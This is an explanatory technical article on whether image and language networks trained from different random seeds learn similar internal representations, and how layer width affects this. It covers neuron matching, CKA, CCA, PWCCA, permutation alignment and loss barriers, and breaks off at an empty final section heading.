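# Network width and the similarity of representations learned from different random initializations

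## What it means for two networks to learn the same representation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple calculations. Those calculations depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them little by little until the network's outputs on a set of examples are good. A second network trained from different random weights usually performs about as well as the first, though its final weights are different. Researchers disagree about how similar the internal computations of two such networks are, and part of the question is whether the networks become more alike as their layers become wider.

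The network is made up of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. In a convolutional network, which processes images by sliding the same small filters over every position, width means the number of filters, or channels.

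A seed is the number that initializes the random number generator before training. It determines the starting weights and usually also the order of the training examples. A comparison "across seeds" compares runs that have the same architecture, data and settings and differ only in these random choices.

To compare two runs, a researcher feeds both networks the same list of inputs and records the activations of one layer in each. The layer's representation of those inputs is a matrix, X for one network and Y for the other, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Row 5 belongs to the same input in both matrices, but the seventh neuron in one network has no particular relation to the seventh neuron in the other. Most of the difficulty in comparing representations comes from this lack of correspondence between columns.

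### Why researchers compare seeds

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starting points, and all of them reached an accuracy between 58.65% and 58.84%. The networks might have learned largely the same internal features, which Li and colleagues called convergent learning, or quite different features that worked equally well. Their accuracy doesn't show which happened, because, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out, two networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations. Li and colleagues had engineering uses for the answer in mind. If neurons correspond across networks, engineers might line them up before averaging the weights of copies that train in parallel. If the networks differ, combining several might outperform any one of them.

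The question matters more to people who try to explain networks by examining their parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a quantity computed from the input, in practice a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They make the speculative claim, which they call universality, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". If the strongest form of this claim is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, and a finding about one network would carry over to others. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time. Olah and colleagues found neurons that detect curves in four image networks of different design, but they described their evidence as anecdotal. They also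 warned that two different features can correlate strongly, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies. This warning applies to every similarity score in this field, since all of them compare activations on a finite set of inputs.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about language models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asking whether two teams with the same architecture and the same data would end up with the same internal components. In their example, a circuit inside a model trained on data about a disease is poor evidence about the disease until someone has found the circuit again in models with other seeds. Theorists have a different reason to hope that networks agree. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a behavior shared by many networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common,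 and so should have a simpler description than any single network.

Agreement across seeds does not by itself show that the features are correct, because a training procedure could produce the same wrong features every time. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency between runs from agreement with the hidden factors that generated the data.

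### Three senses of "the same"

Whether two representations X and Y count as the same depends on which differences one ignores. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, express this choice as a set of allowed matrices, and treat X and Y as equivalent if X = YT for some matrix T in the set. Allowing more matrices makes the definition of sameness looser.

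In the strictest sense in common use, T can only reorder the columns. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so the order of neurons carries no information and any reasonable comparison has to ignore it. The corresponding universality claim is that for each neuron in one network, the other network has a neuron that responds to the same inputs in the same way. The curve detectors of Olah and colleagues are evidence for a claim of this kind, at least for a few simple features.

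A looser sense lets T rotate or reflect the representation as a whole. If each input is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a rotation changes what every neuron does but preserves all the distances and angles between points. The matching universality claim is that separately trained networks share this geometry, so the same inputs are similar to the same degree in each network. What individual neurons do may still depend on the seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) defends a version of this claim for small language models, arguing that networks trained from two seeds learn the same features in the sense that some rotation makes their feature directions match. It also predicts that, once the rotation is corrected for, tools that work on activations should transfer between seeds better than tools that work on weights.

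Neuroscientists have had the same dispute, which Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe as one between "tuning matters" and "geometry is all you need", where tuning means the response pattern of a single neuron. Many different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry, so evidence of shared geometry does not establish whether individual neurons match. Khosla and Williams report that single-neuron tuning recurs across networks more than chance would predict, even in deep layers, which is some evidence that the axes are not arbitrary.

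The loosest of the three senses lets T be any invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions, shrink others and change the angles between axes. The usual argument for it is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so multiplying the activations by T and the next layer's weights by the inverse of T leaves the output unchanged. Two representations that are the same in this sense share a subspace, the set of all response patterns that weighted sums of neurons can produce. The universality claim is then that for every weighted sum of one network's neurons, some weighted sum of the other's gives the same values.

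In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that treating two representations as the same whenever an invertible linear map relates them overlooks too much. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching the activations would change the course of training even if the next layer could in principle undo the stretch. A rotation would not, provided the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as an ordinary Gaussian. They also observe that networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on their largest directions of variation, and an invertible linear map can erase the information about which directions those are. This is a good reason to compare geometry as well as subspaces, but it does not show that individual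 neurons are unimportant, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and rotating its input would generally change its output.

Exact sameness of neurons implies sameness of geometry, which in turn implies sameness of subspaces. None of these implications runs backwards.

### Feature kernels, CKA and CCA

Real networks never match exactly in any of these senses, so researchers score how similar they are. The simplest method for comparing neurons computes the correlation between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, then pairs them to maximize the total correlation.

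The central object for geometry is the feature kernel XX′, where X′ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The kernel's entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their activations, which is the sum of the products of the two rows, neuron by neuron. The kernel has one row and one column per input regardless of the layer's width, so it allows comparisons between layers of different widths. A rotation T does not change the kernel, because TT′ is the identity matrix and therefore (XT)(XT)′ = XTT′X′ = XX′.

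Linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, measures how well two feature kernels agree. First subtract from each column its average, so that every neuron has mean zero over the inputs. Then, for the centered matrices,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, and in one way it is, since Y′X holds the inner product of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. But Kornblith and colleagues use an identity under which ‖Y′X‖² also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of one kernel's entry times the other's. So CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, if one reads each kernel as a long list of numbers. It is 1 when the centered kernels are proportional and 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.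 Directions with more variation count for more. A high score can therefore coexist with disagreement in the many small directions: in the last hidden layer of one image classifier with 64 neurons, Kornblith and colleagues found that two seeds shared a subspace of only about 10 dimensions, which is also the number of classes in the task.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures agreement between subspaces. It finds one weighted sum of neurons in the first layer and one in the second that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the sums already found, and continues until there are as many pairs as neurons in the narrower layer. The average of these correlations is a common summary score. Because CCA allows any weighted sums, an invertible linear change to either layer does not change the result. The average gives a direction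 that accounts for almost none of a layer's activity the same weight as one that accounts for most of it. Later variants such as projection-weighted CCA were designed to correct this.

### A worked example

For example, network A has two neurons. One responds to three inputs with (1, −1, 0), and the other with (0, 1, −1). Network B's representation differs from A's only by a 45-degree rotation.

| | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
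|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Input 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs the neurons in the order shown, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.87. By this measure the networks look related but clearly different, and neither neuron in A has an exact counterpart in B. But the feature kernels are identical. In both networks the inner product of inputs 1 and 2 is −1, that of inputs 1 and 3 is 0, and so on through the matrix. In the CKA formula the numerator is 10 and each norm in the denominator is √10, so CKA is exactly 1.

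Now take a network C that keeps A's first neuron and replaces the second with the sum of the two, (1, 0, −1). This is an invertible linear change but not a rotation. Matching the neurons of A and C gives correlations of 1 and 0.50, CKA falls to 0.70, and CCA gives a perfect score. C is closer to A than B is under neuron matching, but further away under CKA.

The perfect CCA score means very little here, because three inputs allow only two independent response patterns after centering, and any two neurons whose centered responses are not multiples of each other span both. Kornblith and colleagues proved the general result: once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any similarity score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value for every full-rank representation. This is a hazard in studies of wide layers. Correlation between neurons has a different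 limitation, which is that it ignores scale. If A's first neuron is multiplied by ten, each neuron in the new network still has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in A, but the CKA between the two networks drops to 0.80.

### How far the senses differ in real networks

Nelson and colleagues measured the gap in models that people use. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, training objective and data, found the best map of each kind from one model to the other, and recorded the average remaining error as a fraction of the spread of the representation. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the error was 0.219 with reordering alone, 0.150 with a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0.131 with any linear map. For two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Some decline is automatic, because a larger set of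 maps gives more freedom to fit. Still, most of the improvement came from allowing rotation, and also allowing stretching and slanting added little. For these pairs, then, the choice between comparing neurons and comparing geometry matters more than the choice between comparing geometry and comparing subspaces.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks' representations agree up to a linear map and a constant shift at two adjacent layers, then many individual neurons in the earlier layer must also match, up to scale. This follows from the nonlinearity between the layers. A ReLU neuron's response has a kink at zero, which an invertible linear map cannot remove, so a map that works both before and after the nonlinearity must carry the kinks of one network onto those of the other.

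The guaranteed fraction of matching neurons shrinks as the layer gets wider. Let m be the smallest number of neurons with a real nonlinear effect that the layer needs to solve the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the layer's actual width. Then at least a fraction m/d of the neurons must match. If a task needs 50 such neurons, all the neurons in a layer of 50 must match, but the theorem guarantees matches for only a tenth of those in a layer of 500. This is only a lower bound, so finding out whether neurons in wide networks match less often requires measurement.

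## Matching neurons one to one between networks

Li and colleagues measured how many individual neurons recur from one seed to another. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifiers followed the design of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers. They paired each neuron in one network with each neuron in the same layer of another, and computed the correlation between the two neurons' activations over the ImageNet validation images. In the convolutional layers, they treated each channel as one neuron and correlated its activations over positions in the image as well as over images.

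### Pairing neurons by correlation

Li and colleagues used these correlations to pair neurons in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each neuron in the first network with the neuron in the second that it correlates with most, so several neurons in the first network can have the same partner. Matching is the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

In the first layer, one-to-one matching and semi-matching chose the same partner for most neurons. The correlation between a neuron and its semi-matching partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts in the other network and others had no close counterpart. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks had used different numbers of neurons to represent the same feature. For example, if one network has six neurons that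 respond to human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair one of the six with a neuron that responds to something else.

The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. The share of neurons without even a moderately good counterpart followed the same pattern:

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Neurons with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
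|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues compared layers within one architecture and did not vary the width of their networks, so this table cannot establish that wider layers match less well. Layers 2 and 5 have the same number of channels, but layer 5 has twice as many neurons without a counterpart in the other network. Layers 3 and 4 also have equal widths and very different results. Something other than width, probably depth, therefore has a large effect. The fully connected layers are far wider, with up to 4,096 neurons, but they also differ from the convolutional layers in type and depth.

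A neuron with no one-to-one match in the other network might still be represented there by several neurons together. To check this, Li and colleagues fitted linear maps that predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted each target neuron with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 when the map could use all 96 neurons without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted it nearly as accurately as all 256. For comparison, the error was about 0.5 when the penalty was strong enough to make the map almost useless.

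In layers 3 to 5 the maps failed even without a penalty, with errors between 0.43 and 0.48. Li and colleagues did not know whether the features there were specific to each network or the fitting had gone wrong. There is some reason to suspect the fitting, because a mild penalty reduced the error in all five layers. A penalty should not reduce the error on the fitted data if the unpenalized map has converged, so the unpenalized maps had either not converged or overfitted.

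Li and colleagues also clustered the first-layer neurons of both networks by these prediction weights. Most of the smallest clusters contained one neuron from each network. Some larger ones contained four from each, and the two sets of four seemed to span the same four-dimensional subspace. Clustering by correlation instead produced groups of unequal size, such as four neurons in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects. Li and colleagues concluded that networks trained from different seeds share low-dimensional subspaces but span them with different neurons.

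### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, formally defined the idea of shared subspaces. A group of neurons X in one network matches a group Y in the same layer of the other if weighted sums of the neurons in Y can reproduce every neuron in X to within a chosen error, and vice versa. The error limit is a fraction ε of the length of the neuron's activation vector, the list of its activations on all the inputs. With ε = 0.5, the other group has to account for at least 75% of the vector's squared length.

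Combining two matches always gives another match, so each pair of layers has a single largest one, the maximum match. An algorithm finds it by starting with all the neurons in both layers and deleting any that the neurons remaining in the other layer cannot reproduce. Each deletion leaves fewer neurons for reproducing those in the other layer, so the algorithm repeats the check until there are no more to delete. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, which cannot be broken up into smaller matches. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that the networks had learned the same individual neurons.

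Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each design on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, or on ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the maximum match was small, and in the middle layers of deep networks it was almost empty. Layers near the input and output had larger maximum matches, which they attributed to the shared input data and the need to produce the same labels. Even in those layers, they found few small simple matches.

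This looked like strong evidence against convergence because the definition requires only a shared subspace. One would expect networks that fail such a permissive test to fail a neuron-by-neuron test as well.

But the score also has an all-or-nothing cutoff. A neuron that narrowly misses the cutoff counts the same as one with no counterpart in the other network, and removing it can cause other neurons to miss the cutoff too. Every neuron has the same influence on the score, however weakly it responds. The maximum match can therefore be nearly empty even when the networks have a good deal of partial agreement. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity. They compared architectures of several depths but, like Li and colleagues, did not vary the width.

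### Reordering neurons and averaging weights

Most of the evidence on neuron matching and width comes from experiments in which researchers reorder one network's neurons to line up with another's and then average the two networks' weights.

Reordering a layer's neurons changes its incoming weights from W₁ to PW₁, its biases from b₁ to Pb₁, and the next layer's weights from W₂ to W₂P′, where P is a permutation matrix and P′ is its transpose. The network's output stays the same because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and P′P is the identity. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. Training from a random initialization does not favor any of them.

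The order of the neurons matters when averaging two networks' weights. For example, suppose network A computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Its first neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, and its second has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight −1. Network B computes the same function with the two neurons in the opposite order. In the average of the two networks, both neurons have incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and outgoing weight 0, so the output is zero for every input. Swapping B's neurons before averaging gives exactly A.

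The experiment on real networks goes as follows. A researcher trains A and B from different seeds, finds an ordering of B's neurons that lines them up with A's, and computes the loss L, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise above what one would expect from the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L((1−λ)A + λB) − (1−λ)L(A) − λL(B) ]

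If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, meaning that the straight line from one to the other doesn't pass through worse networks.

Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways to find the ordering. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike, much as Li and colleagues did. Weight matching uses no data and tries to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's by reordering B's neurons. This is hard because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time with the others fixed and repeats until the ordering stops changing. It takes seconds to a few minutes. The third method trains the ordering directly to reduce the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers but took much more computation.

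### How the barrier changes with width

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that sufficiently wide networks have almost no barrier between them once their neurons are in the right order. The conjecture covers most of the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of data, is likely to reach.

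Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers without reordering neurons. In networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 neurons, the barrier rose with width and then fell to a low value. It peaked at about the width a network needed to fit its training data. Two-layer convolutional networks behaved the same way. But in the much deeper image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the barrier was high at every width tested. The barrier also rose quickly as they added layers to the shallow designs.

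Their evidence for the conjecture itself was indirect, because their random search for good orderings often failed. They instead took one trained network, shuffled its neurons at random, and measured barriers between the shuffled copies. These barriers depended on width and depth in almost the same way as the barriers between networks from different seeds, as one would expect if independently trained networks were reorderings of each other. This evidence is weak, though, because networks with quite different neurons might also produce similar barriers.

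Entezari and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks have h hidden neurons and d inputs, then for a given input the neurons can be ordered so that the averaged network's output differs from the average of the two outputs by an amount that shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)). Intuitively, a very wide random layer has so many neurons that each one has a close match in the other network, an idea related to the treatment of neurons as independent draws in infinite-width theory. The guaranteed rate is extremely slow. For MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound would take 2¹⁵⁷² times as many neurons. The theorem therefore does not explain why barriers vanish at the widths people use in practice.

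Ainsworth and colleagues used a better search method, weight matching, to align VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at several widths. A barrier remained at normal width, but it shrank to zero as the networks got wider. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20 and four times for VGG-16. On ImageNet, reordering the neurons reduced the barrier by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues guessed that a wider network would remove the rest of the barrier.

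In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) varied the width and depth of fully connected networks and matched neurons by their activations. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, reordering the neurons removed the barrier completely when the layers were wide enough. Narrow networks kept a barrier, and deeper networks had higher ones. Results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 were similar.

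In convolutional networks, by contrast, reordering reduced the barrier, but a notable one remained in most of Benzing and colleagues' settings, including wide networks. The barrier nearly disappeared with a small learning rate (the size of the steps in training) and grew with one close to the point where training becomes unstable. Benzing and colleagues warned that this makes it harder to compare convolutional networks of different widths, since each width responds differently to the training settings. If the barrier falls in a wider network, the cause could be the extra neurons or a learning rate that is effectively smaller for that width.

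In *BUMP* (2026), Kiss, Muntag and colleagues report that ResNet-20 pairs at one and two times normal width still have large barriers after reordering, which fits the overall trend. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (2025), Zhan, Li and Wu studied a simpler case in which a network with a single hidden layer learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As width increases in this case, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. A comparison of only two widths could therefore misrepresent the trend. The peak that Entezari and colleagues saw before reordering is another reason for this caution.

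Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can be aligned by more than reordering neurons. Some of their internal signals do not pass through a nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately, so other transformations can also leave the output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used these additional transformations to align image transformers trained from four seeds, as well as versions of the language model GPT-2. The alignment lowered the barriers, and Kiss and colleagues credit this work with the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity in transformers. The same method could align an image transformer with an internal width of 256 to one with a width of 512. This helps compare networks of different sizes but does not test whether wider transformers agree more. When an alignment uses more than reordering, a low barrier is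 not evidence that individual neurons match.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extended the search to models in which a layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input to some of them. It matched experts as well as neurons and found low barriers for a wide range of designs and datasets.

### What a low barrier shows about features

If reordering B's neurons turned B into an exact copy of A, the barrier would be zero. However, a low barrier does not prove that the neurons match. It means that the averaged networks perform well, which can happen for other reasons.

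Ito and colleagues averaged wide networks without reordering their neurons. As width increased, the averaged network's accuracy rose close to that of the originals. The table gives the accuracy lost by averaging, in percentage points, for networks 16 times their normal width (32 times for ResNet-20).

| Network and dataset | Without reordering | With weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
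| Fully connected, Fashion MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

In three of the four cases, the average loss of accuracy was larger with weight matching, though the results varied a lot between pairs of networks. The loss barrier also came close to zero without reordering when Ito and colleagues first rescaled the outputs to correct the averaged network's confidence.

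Their explanation is that only a small share of the neurons in these wide layers are very active, and that the active neurons in the two networks mostly occupy different positions. Suppose each network has 50 active neurons at random positions in a layer. If the layer has 100 neurons, about 25 positions will be active in both networks. If it has 1,000, only two or three will be. Averaging then mostly combines an active neuron with a nearly silent one, so the averaged network keeps the signals of both networks at reduced strength. Ito and colleagues also found that each network's weights barely respond to the other's activations, so the two sets of signals hardly interfere. The averaged network behaves like an ensemble, in which the outputs of the two models are combined.

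This effect would make the barrier low whether the two networks had the same features at different positions or entirely different features. It depended on strong weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. With a much weaker penalty, the averaged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers even when they were wide. The effect therefore doesn't justify dismissing every result of *Git Re-Basin*. The informative comparison is between the barriers with and without reordering, at the same width and with the same training. Where reordering removes a large barrier, as it did in the networks of Benzing and colleagues, the chosen pairing must be responsible for some of the reduction.

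Even then, paired neurons need not respond identically to every input; they only need to be compatible enough to average. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) attributed low barriers after reordering to a property in which each layer's activations in the averaged network are approximately the average of those in the two original networks. This requires the ReLU's output for the average of two inputs to be close to the average of its outputs for each input, which is true whenever both inputs have the same sign, even if their sizes differ.

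Kiss and colleagues found a sign that wide networks still differ after alignment. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths, aligned pairs of them by reordering neurons, and moved a short way along the line from one network toward its partner. Test accuracy rose slightly, by 0.05 percentage points at four times normal width, 0.12 at eight times and 0.18 at sixteen times. Moving in a random direction did not help, nor did moving toward the partner with its neurons in their original order. Reordering had evidently found a meaningful correspondence, but it had not made the two networks identical, because moving between identical networks would not have changed accuracy.

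It is also unclear how much of the correspondence comes from learning. Benzing and colleagues trained two fully connected networks, found an ordering of the neurons that aligned them, and applied that ordering to the untrained starting weights. The average of the two sets of random weights then classified images well above chance. They could also find such orderings without training the networks. So in wide fully connected networks, some of the agreement comes from similar neurons already present in both random starting points. Convolutional networks did not show the effect.

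A high barrier is also ambiguous, because the search may have missed a good ordering. A realistic network has too many orderings to check them all. Averaging can itself raise the barrier by weakening signals. If two paired neurons have equal variance and a correlation of r, their average has (1 + r)/2 of that variance, or three quarters when r is 0.5. This reduction can build up from layer to layer in a deep network, and restoring the lost variance can lower the barrier without changing any of the pairs. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed an example, with weights not produced by SGD, in which no ordering removes the barrier. It shows that low barriers depend on training as well as architecture.

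A claim that neurons are universal also requires their matches to be consistent across more than two networks. If a neuron in A corresponds to one in B, and that one to a neuron in C, then the neurons in A and C should correspond to each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence does not address this, because researchers choose a new ordering for each pair rather than one ordering per network that aligns it with all the others at once. The study offers the first evidence that such an ordering may be possible under some conditions, since the barriers to interpolating among three networks together fell as the networks became wider.

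## Width sweeps scored with similarity measures

Two studies varied the width of image classifiers and found that wider networks learned more similar representations across random seeds. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, measured similarity with projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a score they designed. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) ran a similar sweep with linear CKA. Neither score requires individual neurons to match, so the results concern shared subspaces and geometry.

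### How PWCCA works

Let X and Y be the centered representations of two layers. The canonical correlations come from the matrix

M = (X′X)^(−1/2) X′Y (Y′Y)^(−1/2)

The two outer factors rescale each layer so that all its directions are uncorrelated and vary equally, which cancels any earlier stretching or slanting. The matrix M holds the correlations between the rescaled layers. Its singular value decomposition is M = UΛV′, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Λ is diagonal. The diagonal entries ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, are the canonical correlations. The matching response patterns in the first layer are hᵢ = X(X′X)^(−1/2)uᵢ, where uᵢ is the i-th column of U. Each pattern has one value per input and length one, and the patterns are uncorrelated with each other.

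The earlier *SVCCA* method (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) discarded each layer's smallest directions of variation, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then averaged the canonical correlations. Morcos and colleagues objected that this treats every remaining direction as equally important. They compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations were still changing long after accuracy had leveled off. The 100 directions that had settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had settled least soon lost their correlation with their earlier state. They concluded that the unstable directions are mostly unnecessary noise. If many directions are noise, two networks can match in every direction that matters and still have a low average correlation.

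PWCCA replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weight of the i-th direction is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

where zⱼ is the list of neuron j's activations, the j-th column of X. The weight is large if the pattern hᵢ accounts for much of the activity of many neurons. The similarity is Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, and the PWCCA distance is one minus this.

Suppose two networks each have a layer of ten neurons, all uncorrelated within the layer. Two neurons carry signals that are identical in both networks, and the other eight carry unrelated noise with a tenth of the amplitude. Two canonical correlations are then 1 and eight are 0, so the plain average is 0.20. PWCCA weights each signal by 1 and each noise direction by 0.1, which gives a similarity of 2/2.8, or 0.71.

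Morcos and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind, with 200 artificial neurons and 2,000 inputs. As they replaced signal dimensions with noise, the plain average fell steeply, SVCCA fell less and PWCCA stayed fairly steady. They had made the noise weaker than the signal because networks usually tolerate the removal of their smallest weights. The test therefore supports PWCCA only where noise is weaker than signal. PWCCA would also discount a useful direction if it were small.

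PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so exchanging X and Y can change the score. The weights also depend on how the patterns are divided among neurons, so rotating a layer can change the score too. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes the dependence on rotation and turns PWCCA into the fraction of one layer's variance that a linear regression on the other layer explains. PWCCA is thus roughly a measure of how well one layer predicts another.

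### The 2018 width experiment

Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with a different seed for each network. At the standard size, the networks had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in the last. They multiplied the width of every layer by the same factor, using 13 factors from 0.25 to 7, so the last layer had between 128 and 3,584 filters. They then averaged each filter's activations over all positions in the image and computed the PWCCA distance between every pair of networks in a group. They did the same for networks with random, untrained weights.

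| PWCCA distance between seeds | Narrowest networks | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.67 | about 0.63 |
| After training | about 0.47 | about 0.28 |

Training reduced the distance by about 0.20 in the narrowest networks and 0.35 in the widest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that width can raise some similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated, so the untrained networks are an important control. The distance between untrained networks fell only slightly as width increased and stopped falling at about 1,000 filters, so most of the trend with width arose during training.

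As a second precaution, Morcos and colleagues compared only 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer of each network, to keep the number of neurons constant. Those 128 filters are the whole layer in the narrowest networks but less than 4% of it in the widest. They argued that sampling a smaller share of the wide layers should, if anything, make the wide networks look less similar, which would work against their finding. This is plausible because a small sample can miss directions that the full layer contains.

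The sampling also helps show what kind of similarity the networks have. Even if two layers of 3,584 filters matched perfectly one to one, random samples of 128 from each would contain only about four or five matching pairs. Yet the samples from wide networks had a lower distance than complete layers from narrow ones. The agreement is therefore probably in weighted sums of filters, with the same directions spread over so many filters that almost any sample captures them. This result supports a claim about shared subspaces in the last layer, but it is not evidence that wider networks share more individual neurons, and it does not cover the earlier layers.

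### Accuracy, labels and learning rates

The wider networks were also more accurate. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues computed the distances from training images and suggested that agreement between seeds might predict test accuracy without separate test data.

But this experiment deliberately varied only width, and any two quantities that change steadily with width will correlate strongly across such a sweep. Extra neurons might directly increase agreement between networks, or they might make networks more accurate, with accurate networks agreeing more at any width. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing networks of different widths at the same accuracy, for example by stopping the wide ones early, or networks of equal width at different accuracies.

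Morcos and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the second kind of comparison. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five of the same design with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffled labels for all five. Networks trained on shuffled labels can only memorize the training images. The early layers agreed equally well within both groups, but the later layers agreed much less among the networks trained on shuffled labels. In those layers, these networks were as far from each other as from the networks trained on correct labels. Agreement can therefore change a great deal without a change in width, and width may affect agreement partly because wider networks learn something more general.

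At the output layer, the memorizing networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but not on test images. They had all learned to produce the same training labels, but by different means. This is a reason for caution about the width experiment, which also measured agreement on training images, in a layer near the output.

Learning rate also affects agreement between networks. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one architecture with different seeds and learning rates, and compared their eighth layers. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, and one cluster was very different from the other four. Many of the networks had similar test accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the clusters. An earlier study had found almost the same clusters by deleting filters one after another and recording how quickly performance declined.

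All networks in the width sweep used the same default learning rate. A given learning rate can affect wide and narrow networks differently, as Benzing and colleagues warned when discussing loss barriers. The sweep may therefore have changed the kind of training as well as the number of neurons.

### Lottery tickets and Gaussian processes

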